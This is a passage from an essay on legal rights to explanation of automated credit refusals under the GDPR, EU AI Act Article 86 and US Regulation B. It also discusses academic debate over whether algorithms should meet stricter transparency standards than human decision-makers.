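On the most natural reading, the right in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, though the date is less clear than it should be. That was the AI Act's general date of application, and an Austrian government manual, the Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), gives it for Article 86. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, but only those in the first three sections of Chapter III. For the systems that Article 86 covers, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* that the new regulation does not change the dates of other obligations.

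Two things weaken the Article 86 right for now. The postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so a lender could argue that none do until December 2027. And if a system is already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply, the Act covers it only if someone later changes its design significantly. A bank that keeps an old scoring system unchanged might therefore never have to give an explanation under Article 86. Until a court decides these points, a refused applicant has a firmer claim under the GDPR if the decision was fully automated.

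How much Article 86 requires is also debatable. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants courts and regulators to read the article in light of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. On this reading, an explanation must give a consumer enough information to recognise a breach of the law, such as biased data or missing human oversight, and to complain to the authorities. BEUC also wants companies to provide explanations without being asked, and to give reasons when they refuse a request.

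The link to complaints makes sense because a right to complain is of little use to someone who can't tell whether anything went wrong. But the phrase "the main elements of the decision" is a weak basis for requiring a lender to disclose how it validated its system. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR right overshadows it.

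### Refusals of credit in the United States

American law has a narrower duty that covers every refusal of credit, whether by a person or a model. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons. The lender cannot meet this duty by writing only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

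Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it may give "length of residence" as a reason. Lenders usually give at most four reasons. An applicant therefore learns which factors mattered but not how much she would have to change them.

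For scoring systems, the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which she fell furthest below all applicants. This is a choice of baseline, and it can change the answer. In the lending example, income gives the applicant 6 points and the default costs her 3:

| Comparison group | Average income | Average defaults | Points lost on income | Points lost on defaults | Main reason |
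|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Default |
| All applicants | 5 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.6 | Income |

In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the main federal regulator of consumer lending, applied these rules to machine learning. It said in a circular that a lender may not use a complex model if doing so prevents the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, in 2023, it warned lenders against ticking the nearest item on its sample form when the real reason was something else. Such guidance is easy to revoke, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty to state specific reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it doesn't depend on any circular.

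The differences between the three laws are easier to see in the letters that a lender might write to the applicant with an income of 30,000 and one default:

| Law | What the letter might tell her |
|---|---|
| GDPR | We used your income and your record of defaults. With an income of 40,000, or without the default, our system would have approved the loan. |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An automated system scored your application below our usual minimum. Our loan officer relied on that score and saw no reason to depart from it. The main factors were your income and a default. |
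| Regulation B | We refused your application because of a default on your credit record and your income. |

### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that regulators may be holding algorithms to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. They point to evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, even to the people who make them. A judge can explain why she imposed a sentence, but nobody expects her to describe what happened in her brain, and the reasons she gives may be rationalisations.

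Zerilli and colleagues base their proposal on Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which explains behaviour by beliefs, goals and reasons instead of by mechanism. People justify their actions to each other in this way. Zerilli and colleagues therefore argue that a justification of an algorithm's decision should take a similar form, and that this is preferable to describing the algorithm's internal structure. On their view, someone refused a loan should be told "you had a default" rather than shown a diagram of neurons.

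Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* that a double standard is sometimes right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be more transparent than people, and discuss what this means for automated transport. If a human driver runs a stop sign because he was looking at his phone, that reason is enough to understand the mistake and to blame him for it. But if a driverless car runs one because it "believed" there was no sign, engineers still need to know whether a sticker on the sign caused the error, and whether every other car with the same software would make it.

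There are further reasons to treat models and loan officers differently. One model may decide millions of applications, so a single flaw can affect far more people than one loan officer's prejudice could. A model is also easier to examine. A bank can quickly rerun it on the same application with one fact changed, whereas a loan officer asked to reconsider a case would remember the first decision. If better evidence about why a model made a decision is easy to get, asking for it isn't unfair to the model or its owner.

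The laws described above are closer to what Zerilli and colleagues want than one might expect from the debate. Regulation B applies the same rule to human and automated refusals. The Court of Justice rejected both the bare formula and the step-by-step description, and asked for an explanation that an ordinary person can use. It also requires the explanation to match what the system did. This is stricter than everyday practice between people, since a loan officer's sincere but mistaken account of her own reasoning would probably satisfy most customers.

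### Reliability and the chance to object

London (2019) makes a more fundamental objection in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, arguing that careful tests of accuracy matter more than explanations for medical AI, as similar tests do for drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they use lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is still uncertain. Trials had shown that these drugs helped, whereas plausible theories about mechanisms have often misled doctors.

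In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) reaches a similar conclusion by asking why people want interpretability. They may want to know whether a model's outputs are justified or whether it discriminates. Krishnan argues that interpretability is only a means to these ends, and that there are often other means. For instance, an auditor can find out whether a lender treats two groups differently by comparing its decisions on applicants who are otherwise alike. This may work better than sending explanations to individuals, since no single applicant can see the pattern across decisions.

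The argument is strong for a patient choosing a treatment, because the doctor and the patient want the same outcome and a trial can measure it. The argument is weaker for someone who wants to object to a decision already made about her. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people and 95% of the refusals are right. The other 500 people have a good reason to object, but they can't tell from the accuracy figure that they are among the 500. If the refusal letter mentions a default, an applicant who has never defaulted can tell that she has grounds to object.

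Reliability is also harder to measure in lending than in a drug trial. A bank learns whether the borrowers it accepted repaid, but it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have. It therefore has to estimate the model's accuracy on refusals from other people's repayments, though this is the figure that matters most to the people refused. The bank could test the estimate, at some cost, by lending to a random sample of applicants the model would refuse.

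Mittelstadt's *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* separates questions about how a system produced an output from questions about how people designed, tested and governed it. London's evidence answers questions of the second kind. A refused applicant may need answers to both, because an error in her file and a badly tested model are grounds for different complaints.

To contest a decision, an applicant also needs someone with the authority to change it. An accurate explanation is of little use to her if the clerk who reads her reply can only run the same model again on the same file. The Court of Justice treated the right to an explanation as existing mainly so that people can effectively use their rights to give their view and contest the decision.
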